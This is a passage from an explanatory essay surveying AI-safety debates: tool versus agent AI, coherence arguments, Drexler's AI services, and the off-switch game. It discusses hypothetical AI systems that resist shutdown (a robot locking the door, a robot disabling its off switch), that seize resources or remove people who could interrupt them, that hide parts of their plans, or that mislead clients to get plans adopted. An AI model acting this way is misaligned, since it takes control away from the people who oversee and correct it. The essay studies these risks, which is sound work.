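Yudkowsky claimed that an AI built on the wrong mathematics would go wrong in much the same way whether it was called a tool or an agent, but he didn't think the two were equally dangerous. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a reader attributed to the institute the view that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent. Yudkowsky said that he didn't believe this and didn't mean to deny all difference in safety. This leaves Karnofsky with a weaker version of his proposal, in which having the AI display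 its results and a human decide what to do makes disaster less likely, but someone still has to specify the goal.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) added a worry about the search itself. A sophisticated planner may begin by planning how to search, including what data to gather and how much computing power to use. It might find a plan that starts with acquiring more computers and getting rid of people who could interrupt it. The planner could do damage this way only if it could act on the world during its search. Karnofsky had tried to rule that out by giving the program a fixed set of data, but a planner that can rent computers or run experiments to answer a question would be more useful.

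### When the best plan is an agent

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, argued in *Tools want to become agents* (2014) that a tool that worked exactly as Karnofsky intended might still recommend turning itself into an agent. A planner looks for the best use of its owner's resources, and the AI is one of those resources, perhaps the most powerful. Suppose the transport department's tool compares a plan in which officials read its recommendations each morning with one in which it controls the traffic lights and redirects buses every few seconds. The second plan cuts delays by more, so the tool lists it first. The more intelligent the tool is, the more the department loses by consulting it only once a day.

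The plan needn't be so explicit. Officials might adopt a complicated scheme that hands control to the program as a side effect, or they might come to consult it so often and follow its advice so faithfully that it is an agent in practice. Armstrong adds that a tool might conceal this part of its plan, depending on the preferences its programmers had given it. This assumes that the tool has preferences, which Karnofsky denied. Despite Armstrong's title, the rest of his argument doesn't require the tool to want anything, because the plan only has to score highest.

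One commenter objected that a tool told to do something finite "and stop" would obey, and so wouldn't create an agent that carried on. Armstrong answered that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop can still suggest making itself an agent. The commenter also pointed out that Google Maps, asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells, doesn't give directions to Timbuktu. But Google Maps considers only roads, and Armstrong's argument concerns planners general enough to consider how people use them. He accepted that he had shown the problem only in a toy case, and that finding out how far it applies to real systems would be a much longer project.

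The officials could also reject the plan, but they would be giving up shorter delays. People often let a program act on its own without any suggestion from the machine. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's critique said he usually writes a program to answer a question and, once its answers prove reliable, lets it act with as little human input as possible. He had needed long experience and many errors to learn how to stop such programs from making a mess, and they still surprised him.

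In discussing AIXI, Karnofsky wrote that more automation might be appropriate once people were confident that the system reliably produced safe policies. By his account, a tool could be a stage in testing an agent. That is a sensible way to develop software, but it makes tool AI less of an alternative to agents than it first appears.

### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will beat tools both in the market and in intelligence, and that competition will make the move to agents very hard to resist. His economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less, because the other steps take up a growing share of the total time. If human approval takes half the total time, no improvement to the program can make the whole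 process more than twice as fast.

For example, suppose a delivery firm's program takes ten minutes to plan a change of route, and a dispatcher takes another ten minutes to check it. Programmers then make the program a hundred times faster, so that it plans a change in six seconds. With the check, each change still takes ten minutes and six seconds, which is only 1.98 times as fast as before. Removing the dispatcher would have doubled the speed of the original system, but it makes the improved system 101 times as fast, since 606 seconds become six. The faster the program gets, the more speed the firm gives up by keeping a person in the process. The firm could hire more dispatchers to handle more changes at once, but each change would still wait ten minutes to be checked.

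This pressure varies widely between industries. In high-frequency trading, where programs compete over fractions of a second, a firm that waited for human approval would lose every trade. But if a drug company's ethics committee takes a month to approve a trial that lasts three years, removing the committee saves less than 3% of the time. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one step can't save more time than that step takes, so the company has little reason to replace its committee, however good its software becomes.

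Besides causing delay, people make mistakes. Gwern's best example is advanced chess, in which each side is a person with a computer. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters won games by choosing among moves the program suggested. From around 2007, wins came increasingly from human errors that the other side's program could exploit, including clicks on the wrong square. The human contribution shrank largely to preparing openings before the game.

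Someone who approves a machine's choices all day may also lose the skill needed to judge them, like a driver who has followed satellite navigation for years. The approval then becomes a formality, which weakens Karnofsky's argument that tool AI is safe as well as his argument that it is useful. Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue because people want things done for them rather than advice on how to do them.

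### Learning by choosing

Gwern considers the second half of his case more important. He argues that a tool will do worse than an agent even at answering questions, because a system that can choose what to look at learns faster.

Suppose a laboratory wants to find, to within one degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a glue fails. A system that receives test results at random temperatures will need roughly a thousand before two fall close enough on either side of the answer. A system that chooses its own tests starts at 500 degrees, then tries 750 if the glue holds or 250 if it fails. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests are enough. Real problems are messier, but Gwern cites theoretical results with the same pattern, in which the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the required precision instead of in proportion to it.

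A system can get some data only by acting. Random movements of a robot arm will almost never grip an object, so a recording of a million of them may contain nothing to learn from. An arm that can try its best guess, measure how close it came, and adjust will eventually learn to grip the object. Gwern also discusses AlphaGo, the program that Google DeepMind built for the board game Go. It first learned to predict human moves, then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, partly because it could explore positions that had never come up in human games. A program trained only on human games may also respond badly to very poor moves, since good players hardly ever make them.

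He also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, so it can do whatever a tool can do, and it can do better where other actions help. He admits that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

The argument about learning is convincing, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the essay's title suggests. Gwern counts almost any choice a system makes as agency, including which part of an image to examine and how long to keep calculating. A program can make such choices without preferences about the world. AlphaGo, for example, chose moves and learned from the results, but it had no more reason than an ordinary chess program to resist being switched off. Gwern shows that purely passive systems will often lose to systems that choose, but not that the winners will have the goals that make instrumental convergence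 dangerous. The risk is greater where learning requires action in the real world, as with the robot arm or a company's experiments on its customers.

Gwern's notion of agency is so wide that he questions even Karnofsky's model of a tool, Google Maps. Google presumably tests variants of Maps on its users and keeps those that increase use or advertising revenue. Drivers follow the directions, which changes the traffic, and their phones report the new traffic back to Google. Gwern therefore calls Google Maps a "secret agent". Whether it is a tool depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The route-finding program alone fails the causal test for agency, but the larger system, including the company and its experiments, would probably adapt to what drivers did and might well pass.

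### Barak's forklift

By 2023 the most generally capable AI systems were language models, trained mostly to predict existing text. This was a problem for Gwern's claim that agents learn better. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) draws an analogy with physical strength. The strongwoman Olga Liashchuk can carry a 300-kilogram yoke for 24 metres in under twenty seconds. Barak is much weaker, but with a forklift he is stronger than she is. If strength means what someone can get done, it can belong to a person and a machine together, and the machine needs no goals of its own.

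He thinks that GPT models can supply intelligence in the same way. Their developers use most of the computing power to train them to continue a sequence from its beginning. Many problems fit that form, since an answer can be treated as the continuation of a question. The resulting model can serve the goals of a person or of an AI agent. Developers can even turn the model into such an agent by training it further or instructing it to act as one.

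When readers raised Gwern's essay with him, Barak accepted that agents are useful and that people would build them, but he disagreed about where their intelligence would come from. In his view, tools and agents specialise more than they compete. He argued that prediction on static data is the most efficient known way to turn computing power into intelligence, because the data already exist. A model can't go through trillions of training steps if it has to act and wait for a result at each one. On this view, a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4 would consist of a huge predictor, accounting for 99.9% of the computation, and a thin layer that applies it to trading.

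This is a good answer to Gwern on learning, at least for the models of early 2023, because human text already records the results of many choices and experiments, and a model can learn from them without acting. It is a weaker answer on safety, because the thin layer could determine what the trading agent pursues even if it took only 0.1% of the computation. Barak doesn't claim that the problem is solved. He infers that if agents share the same predictor, a world of many competing agents is more likely than one dominated by a single agent, but he adds that such a world might not be any safer.

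### Scoring the prediction

In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, Ben West (2023) asked readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum who had been right, eleven years after Karnofsky's critique and less than five months after ChatGPT's release. One reader credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning in the end because developers were turning it into agents as fast as they could. Another thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI had become much more general than the supporters of tools would have predicted but was also, to this reader's surprise, extremely non-agentic.

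A longer reply to West's post tested the older picture of agents against a story that the institute's Nate Soares had used in 2017, in which a machine goes to disastrous lengths to maximise the chance that a cauldron is full. The commenter expected a robot controlled by a language model to fill the cauldron without flooding the room, and to stop when asked. Another reply attributed this to training on human text, which had taught the models what people mean by such a request. This weakens the part of Yudkowsky's argument that relied on programmers writing down everything people value, though a model that understands a request may still have no reason to carry it out.

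The replies disagreed partly because Karnofsky had set no date for his prediction and no measure of success. "Default" could mean the first kind of general AI that anyone built, the most common kind, or the kind that prevailed after years of competition. In April 2023, "tool" seemed a good description of the first kind built, but the later move to agents counts against his prediction about the kind that would prevail.

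No one had an agreed way to measure how tool-like a system is. A language model that prints a plan for a holiday seems to be a tool. If a few lines of code send the same output to a browser and book the flights, the combined system behaves as an agent, though the model hasn't changed. That added code is Tallinn's "master" program from 2011. Any count of tools and agents therefore depends on what people attach to the model.

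Karnofsky had also pictured a tool that would score possible actions in a separate step and display the scores, so that a person could see why it ranked one plan above another. ChatGPT displays its answers and leaves the user to act, as he predicted, but it doesn't work from a list of scored actions that anyone could inspect. He had based his argument that a tool would have no reason to mislead anyone on how the tool worked, so the success of chatbots did little to confirm his argument.

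Yudkowsky's side has since made a stronger claim. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Soares, argues that engineers can't keep an AI docile just by wanting it to be, because training a system to be effective tends to make it more driven. If that is right, an engineer who leaves out the "execute" step could still end up with an agent. The claim depends on capable systems acquiring goals whether or not anyone intends it, which Omohundro had tried to show with his reasoning about consistency.

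## Must a capable AI pursue goals? Coherence arguments and AI services, from 2018

If Omohundro's argument from consistency were sound, anyone could predict that capable machines will have goals, without knowing who will build them or how. In 2018, researchers began to challenge the argument. Around the same time, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, described how AI might come to do almost any job without anyone building a general agent.

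### Paying to go in circles

The usual illustration of the argument is a money pump, such as the pizza example in Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A diner prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose he has a slice of mushroom pizza and a dollar, and will pay a cent to swap any slice for one he prefers. He swaps mushroom for pineapple, pineapple for onion, and onion for mushroom. He then has a mushroom slice again but only 97 cents, and after 33 such rounds he has a mushroom slice and one cent.

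If he had refused every swap, he would have the same pizza and more money. Decision theorists call his strategy dominated, meaning that another strategy open to him does better in some respect he cares about and worse in none. He could avoid this by ranking the three toppings from best to worst, in any of the six possible orders.

Inconsistent rates of exchange cause the same trouble. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then trades one orange for two apples and another for three. She ends with an orange and five apples, which is a loss of three apples no matter how much she likes oranges. To avoid such losses, she has to trade as if each fruit had a fixed value relative to the other, and a utility function records such values.

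Yudkowsky admits that perfect consistency takes too much computing for any real machine. But he argues that if a powerful AI still acted inconsistently in some way, people probably couldn't see it, so they might as well treat the AI as consistent.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Behind the examples stands the result that von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts online as EJT, sets out its four conditions in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). In slightly looser words, they are:

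- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z. The diner breaks this condition.
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect into two lotteries doesn't change which one the agent prefers. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water.
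- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that the odds stop mattering. Someone who prefers $20 to $10, and $10 to a broken leg, would give up a sure $10 for a chance of $20 if the risk to the leg were small enough, and would refuse if it were large enough.

An agent chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function if and only if its preferences meet all four conditions. The utility numbers are partly arbitrary, since doubling them all or adding a million to each would leave every choice the same.

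The theorem does not cover money pumps or what the agent prefers. To conclude from it that a capable machine would be dangerous, one must also assume that capable machines avoid dominated strategies, that avoiding them requires all four conditions, and that a machine which maximises expected utility will behave like Omohundro's chess robot. Thornley argued against the second assumption in 2023. Rohin Shah, an AI-safety researcher then at Berkeley, had already argued against the third.

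### A utility function for a twitching robot

Shah argued in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises the function that assigns 1 to histories in which the robot twitches at every moment it is running, and 0 to all others, where a history is a complete record of what happens to the robot and what it does. The twitching robot always scores 1, the highest possible score, so it perfectly maximises expected utility.

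The robot is also harmless. Suppose a technician is about to unplug it, and it can either twitch once before being unplugged or spend one moment locking the door and then twitch a thousand times. If it is unplugged, U is 1. If it locks the door, U is 0, because it ran for a moment without twitching. Now suppose a different function, V, counts twitches. V is 1 if the robot is unplugged and 1,000 if it locks the door, so a robot that maximised V would lock the door. Both robots are consistent, but only the one that maximises V has a goal in the sense that worries people.

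We can construct U for any program by assigning the value 1 to every history in which the machine did what its program dictates, and 0 to all the others. This works even for the diner, because a history in which he pays a cent at every swap can have the value 1. His preferences seemed incoherent in the money pump only because everyone assumed he cared about slices and cents and not about the swapping. In a comment on a later post by Shah, Adrià Garriga-Alonso extended the point to a screwdriver, which "optimises" for passing on the force that someone applies to it, and a rock, which "optimises" for keeping its molecules together.

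So if all we know about a machine is that it is consistent, we can't infer anything about what it will do, including whether it will resist being switched off. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, accepts this. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), Shah still called it quite likely that a superintelligent system would have goals by default, because goal-directed systems are economically efficient. But people can respond to economic pressure, unlike a theorem, by looking for another efficient design.

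### Preferences with gaps

Thornley challenged completeness, the condition that an agent must either prefer one of two options or be indifferent between them. It seems the least controversial of the four conditions, because an agent faced with two options has to pick something. In his example, a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg and the dollar. If the dollar makes no difference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

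Philosophers have tried to build a money pump against her. She starts with the egg and a dollar. Someone offers to swap both for a later choice between the album and the egg alone. She might agree, since she doesn't prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. She might then choose the egg, since she doesn't prefer the album to the egg either, and end up a dollar poorer than she started.

But none of her preferences led her to do it. Thornley points out that she can adopt a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Under this policy, she takes the album after giving up the egg and the dollar. The policy never makes her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can see the offers coming. She gives up the egg and the dollar only if something that isn't worse will be available, so she always has a permitted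 option. She also never prefers a forbidden option to a permitted one, because a forbidden option is worse than the egg and the dollar, and by transitivity anything worse than that option is forbidden too.

Thornley checked the other results that writers on AI had called coherence theorems and found that none filled the gap in the argument. Dutch book arguments, which show how a bookmaker can exploit someone whose probabilities don't add up, constrain beliefs but not preferences. The complete class theorem, a result from statistics, assumes complete preferences. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four conditions in 2022, but his arguments for the three conditions other than completeness assume that preferences are complete.

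Thornley's title overstates his case. Yudkowsky had claimed only that each way of defeating oneself has a matching kind of consistency, and the pizza example still supports that. The album's owner also looks less unusual to an observer than Thornley suggests, because once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she chooses exactly as if she preferred the album to the egg.

A gap in someone's preferences also doesn't mean that she lacks goals. The woman might still use force to protect both the egg and the album. Thornley's objection blocks the inference from competence to a single utility function, but a machine without one could still pursue many goals. Preference gaps would matter more for safety if engineers could choose where they fall. If a machine had no preference between shutting down at noon and running until evening, and no small improvement to either option would create one, it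 would have no reason to use resources to keep itself on.

### What the argument still supports

The best defence of the coherence argument treats it as describing a pressure toward goal-directed behaviour, not as a proof. Katja Grace makes this defence in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). Suppose a household AI usually buys the cheapest groceries but sometimes pays for a series of swaps that ends with the brand it started with. Its developers have a reason to fix the loop, and so does the AI if it can edit its own program. After the fix, it pursues cheap groceries more steadily than before. A machine that already cares somewhat about outcomes is therefore under pressure to care about them consistently. The twitching robot is under no such pressure because it loses nothing by twitching.

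In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it overlooks that a system will look goal-directed when a utility function is useful for predicting its behavior. To write down U for the twitching robot, an observer must already know what the robot does, so U predicts nothing new. But someone who knows only that a chess program tries to win can predict that it will beat them, even though they can't predict its moves. The measure that MacDermott and colleagues proposed relies on much the same idea.

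The strongest reason to expect goal-directed systems comes from training. Suppose developers train a warehouse robot and score it by the boxes it delivers each hour. Driving in circles lowers the score, so training removes the circling and any preference for it, leaving behaviour that gets boxes delivered. This is a good argument, but it depends on how the robot is scored and very little on the mathematics of consistency. A model scored on predicting the next word of a page is under no comparable pressure to bring anything about. Whether capable AI will have goals therefore depends heavily on what people choose to train it to do.

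### Machines without goals

Shah's 2019 post lists some models to explore. The first is a system that applies common sense to instructions in ordinary language. Someone who asks it to tidy the garage can interrupt and ask for lunch instead, and the system won't lock the garage door to finish the first job, because it has learned that people don't want that. Shah suggests that it could acquire this common sense by learning human norms, which most people seem to pick up very accurately, instead of working out everything that humans value. The second is corrigible AI, which helps its overseers correct it, an idea that Paul Christiano, another AI-safety researcher, had been developing. The third is Drexler's collection of services.

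An engineer could build a version of each by writing down a goal, such as "follow orders without doing anything people would call crazy", and having the system maximise it. Shah doesn't want those versions, because a small mistake in the goal could be disastrous. He hopes for systems whose good behaviour comes from how they reason, so that there is no utility function to get slightly wrong. He says he doesn't know how to build one.

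Readers added to the list, including Steven Byrnes, who proposed an oracle that doesn't consider the effects of its own answers. Someone asks it a question, it searches its model of the world for a fixed number of steps, and it prints its best guess. Byrnes argued that such an oracle could never deceive or manipulate anyone, because both require predicting how the listener will react. By that argument, it couldn't deliberately drive Yudkowsky's patient to despair.

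This restriction makes the oracle less useful when its answer can affect the outcome. Suppose a newspaper asks whether a shaky bank will survive the month, and intends to print the reply. If the oracle says that the bank will probably fail, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and bring it down, whereas they may stay if it says that the bank is safe. The oracle has to ignore this effect, so it can only forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast. The restriction doesn't matter for a question about the melting point of a metal, because the forecast can't change the answer.

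Byrnes said that how to build the oracle was an open question. Training could easily undo the design, for example if a company kept the version its customers rated highest, because a flattering answer affects ratings even if nothing in the program represents the customer. Six years later, Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI made a similar indifference to consequences a formal requirement.

Byrnes also suggested doing without questions and answers by extracting the model of the world from a very capable AI and browsing it like an encyclopedia. A doctor could look up Alzheimer's disease and find it explained through a few other concepts, each with its own entry. A campaigner could add an imaginary political movement against squirrels and see how the journalists and politicians in the model respond. This assumes that people could read such a model easily, which was far out of reach in 2019. Garriga-Alonso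 proposed logic programs, which search for a proof or disproof of a statement from a database of facts. Shah agreed that these have no goals, but if someone asks one which action would maximise some quantity and then acts on the reply, the person and the program together will be goal-directed.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had written on AI safety for many years, was about equally pessimistic about goal-directed agents and the alternatives to them. In the comments on *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, he gave three advantages of goal-directed agents. There is already a body of theory about them that might one day allow rigorous safety proofs. They are efficient without further effort, while an alternative has to be made both efficient and safe, and may turn into an agent in the process. And an agent with the right goal wouldn't depend on people who might be corrupt, confused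 or unable to cooperate.

Shah thought there was no time for a rigorous theory and that an informal solution would probably be enough. On efficiency, he replied that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, so the alternatives don't need to be as efficient to compete if developers can be persuaded of the danger. He also noted that an agent's goal has to come from people, with all their faults. Dai answered that it could come from idealised people, based on what humans would want after much better reflection. Shah granted that an agent with such a goal might avoid some human failings, and that he didn't know whether a system without goals would do as well.

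### A world of services

Drexler's proposal, Comprehensive AI Services, is much more detailed than the others on Shah's list. He sets it out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a long report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. A service performs a bounded task with bounded resources and then stops. His main example is translation, where both the input and the output are text. A superhuman translator might need extensive knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. But if its developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, it will use its computation to translate the current page, because modelling how readers will vote after reading it would only slow the translation.

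Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, usually a reason for alarm, supports Drexler's argument here because it allows a very intelligent system to have no goal beyond translating a page in the next ten seconds. Drexler argues that instrumental convergence is strong only for goals whose scope and time horizon are both indefinite.

The services improve through automated research. AI will gradually automate human tasks of every kind, including the parts of AI research that people still do, so each advance will help to produce the next. In 2019 programs were already searching for better network designs and training methods, within limits that people set. Earlier writers had usually imagined this feedback inside one machine that rewrites itself. Drexler places it in the research process as a whole, which produces stable products, such as a translator, that developers can test before release and that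 don't contain the machinery that trained them.

Suppose a water company wants to know which of its pipes will burst. One service interprets the request and asks whether a false alarm costs more than a missed leak. Others suggest a design, train a model, test it on last winter's records, and monitor it in use. When the company later wants a timetable for its repair crews, the same services build one. None of them has a lasting goal involving the company's pipes. A collection of services that can develop any new service people ask for has general ability, and Drexler sees no need to add a general agent.

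Drexler also considers whether a planning service would manipulate its clients. Suppose one plan would save a city $10 million if the council adopted it, but has a 30% chance of adoption, while another would save $6 million and has a 90% chance. A planner scored on the savings it brings about would propose the second, because its expected savings are $5.4 million rather than $3 million. It could also raise its score by describing either plan misleadingly. A planner that ranks plans by what they would save *if* adopted would propose the first and gain nothing from persuasion. Drexler's distinction is sound, but a council may well hire the adviser it finds most convincing, and he concedes that competition may still favour systems that produce "perversely appealing messages".

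Gwern argued that competition would push people out of decision-making. Drexler agrees for tactical decisions in markets and battles, where reaction time counts. He thinks the incentive to hand over control of strategic decisions is weak, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice. He also warns that AI services could empower criminals, make addictive products more addictive, and make it easier to build the dangerous agents that his scheme does not rely on. He wanted more research on the conditions under which a system of services starts to behave like an agent.

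### Putting the services together

Richard Ngo, an AI-safety researcher who had discussed the scheme with Drexler over several months, expected services to replace people in most difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AI. But he doubted that the services would stay separate. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he argued that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

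Ngo's own essay was an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and that impression changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how to divide the work between a service that understands ideas and a service that writes essays. Engineers could let the parts learn their own roles and ways of communicating, and training a whole system together was already beating systems with hand-designed parts. But then nobody would know what each part did. Ngo observes that one could just as well call each lobe of the human brain a service, and that the combination would be as unsafe as any other agent.

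Many tasks also draw on the same abilities. If AI services for writing essays, practicing law and planning all need to understand people and learn quickly, it would be cheaper to build one system with those abilities than to train three systems separately.

Even a successful system of services might turn into an agent. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on the advice of one AI or the execution of another, the firm has no reason to keep a human in the job, and somebody may give the combined system a goal like maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous. Something must also choose which services to combine for a new task. That overseer would need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to follow complicated plans to completion.

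Shah had suggested keeping each part short-lived, with a planner that works for an hour and an executor that spends an hour on the next step and leaves instructions for its successor. If each executor faithfully follows its predecessor's notes, the chain could pursue one project for a year even though no executor plans beyond its own hour. The goal would be in the notes, which people could read. That is an advantage over an agent whose plans exist only inside a neural network, but only if someone has time to read the notes and they mean what they seem to mean.

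Ngo thought a world of services was much less likely to end in catastrophe than a world of unified agents, but he concluded that researchers should mostly study the agents. He reasoned that cutting a 50% risk by a tenth prevents more harm than cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths, since it removes 5 percentage points instead of 4.5. His conclusion follows only if both kinds of AI are coming. If people can still choose services, showing that services work would be very valuable.

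*Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022) compares this choice to its author's experience as an investor. The author owns shares in many companies and mostly rewards them for maximising the discounted value of their future profits, without trying to predict how much each will spend on research. Drexler wants to keep open-ended goals like this away from AI services, but the author uses this one because monitoring every decision would cost too much. The author expects people to be tempted for the same reason to make superhuman systems more agent-like, though the comparison with companies weakly suggests that they will postpone the riskiest steps until the systems are already superhuman.

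### One model for many tasks

In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Matthew Barnett (2023) assessed how well the report had held up after four years. He still agreed with much of it but said it had missed foundation models, large models that developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to particular tasks with a little more training. Drexler's report had given him the impression that companies would train a separate system from scratch for each job, starting with the cheapest.

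Barnett illustrated the difference with invented prices. If automating any task costs $1 trillion, ten tasks cost $10 trillion, and companies will work through them slowly. Suppose instead a general model costs $999 billion, and adapting it to a task costs $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but all ten cost $1.009 trillion, so once anyone has automated one task, the rest follow quickly. Barnett didn't expect the change to come overnight, because models become more general gradually. He guessed that models able to do almost every human job would need between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much training computation as models barely able to do a few valuable ones.

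Ngo had predicted something like this in his point about shared abilities. This development also puts a few firms in charge, because only they can afford the largest models. Most services will be derived from one of those models, so a flaw in it could spread through the whole economy. Barnett thought the advantage of having only a few developers to regulate roughly offset this danger. He still expected some specialisation, because a small model that only translates is cheaper to run than one that could also manage a company.

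Barnett credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unit. This started a long argument in the comments on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*. One reader objected that the copies of GPT-4 are identical, have the same memories and nearly the same values, and show no sign of rival factions, so they resemble one agent more than an economy of separate products. Barnett answered that GPT-4 doesn't plot or coordinate with its copies over the long term, and that it is a bounded service, though an unusually general one. The reader replied that this reflected how OpenAI chose to sell it, and that developers were already moving towards agents.

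The evidence from 2023 suggests that each side was partly right. Drexler was right that a system could have very broad knowledge and still do one bounded job at a time, which his critics had found hard to imagine. He was wrong to expect that general ability would come mainly from combining many specialised products. That error matters for safety because the boundaries between products were meant to let people check what passed between them. Another commenter proposed restoring some of those boundaries by erasing a model's memory after each small task, passing on only the information that the next task needs, and having a model from a different company check the work. The commenter had found that GPT-4 could recognise that its own output broke the rules when it examined that output in a fresh session, without the prompt that had caused it.

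Drexler has since written about "open agencies", in which many separate systems plan, criticise and act under human direction. He has also written about Paretotopia, a future in which nearly everyone gains. He accepts that dangerous superintelligent agents may emerge easily, perhaps unavoidably, and wants people to already have powerful alternatives when they do. *Reframing Superintelligence* had already argued that AI security services could constrain such agents.

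A reader's guide, *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, identifies a deep rejection of anthropomorphism as one cornerstone of his thinking. He returned to the theme in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), which starts from the point that every intelligence people have known came from biological evolution, and that this has shaped their intuitions about what intelligence must be like. An animal that didn't try to stay alive would leave few descendants, but developers select a translation system for how well it translates, whether or not it tries to stay switched on.

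That is a good reason to doubt that AI will have a survival instinct merely because it is intelligent. But it doesn't apply to Omohundro's chess robot, which resisted being unplugged without any such instinct. A system that a company trains to run a factory for a year has something to gain from staying on, unlike a translator that finishes its page in ten seconds, and the company may pay more for the factory system.

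## AI designed to cooperate, from 2016

A system that runs a factory would have less reason to resist being switched off if it were still learning what the factory's owner wanted. In 2016 researchers including Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell at Berkeley expressed this idea mathematically. Their machine could still act, but it had no single fixed objective.

### The off-switch game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines what researchers now usually call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive identical payoffs, but only the human knows what the payoffs depend on. If a factory owner throws away a batch of blue chairs, the robot has to work out whether she dislikes the colour or found a crack.

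*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a single decision by a robot that has a plan, such as rearranging the production line overnight. The robot can carry out the plan at once, bypassing its owner, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can announce the plan and wait for the owner to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −5. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the owner always judges correctly, she will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. This is the highest of the three values, so the robot waits.

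Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot of this kind never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and that it gains whenever it thinks its plan could turn out either good or bad, even if it is very confident in the plan. The proof requires the person's choice to depend on how good the plan is. If the owner pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 2, and the robot would have no reason to leave the switch working.

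Real owners make mistakes. If the owner errs 30% of the time, she approves a good plan in only 70% of cases and a bad one in 30%. Waiting for her is then worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.3 × (−5) = 3.6, which is less than the 4 the robot expects from acting without her, so it acts. The two options are equal at an error rate of 25%. That threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident in the plan. At 90% confidence, it would defer only to an owner who erred about 5% of the time or less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think ignoring the person is sometimes right. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

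This machine is still an optimiser and a goal-directed agent, because it maximises how well things turn out for the owner. It waits when waiting has the higher expected value (6 against 4), and it disables the switch when doing that has the higher expected value (4 against 3.6). Its uncertainty about what people want gives it a reason to accept correction from those it considers competent. It loses that reason if it becomes confident in a mistaken view of what they want or underestimates their judgement.

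Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating the robot's uncertainty makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also noted that in their game the robot can learn about the owner's wishes only from the switch. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source, and decide for itself.

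### Larger games and more people

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid. *AssistanceZero* (2025) moved to a world like that of the video game Minecraft, in which the human could have any of roughly 10<sup>400</sup> goals. Despite this big advance, planning remains hard. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the general calculation as still too slow for a robot to do while it is working, and solves it exactly only where a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty.

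*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant to learn to work together over many rounds, with a guaranteed payoff that approaches about 63% of the best achievable. It proves that no efficient method can guarantee more unless the problem classes RP and NP are the same, which most computer scientists doubt. This limit applies to the worst case, and ordinary tasks may be much easier.

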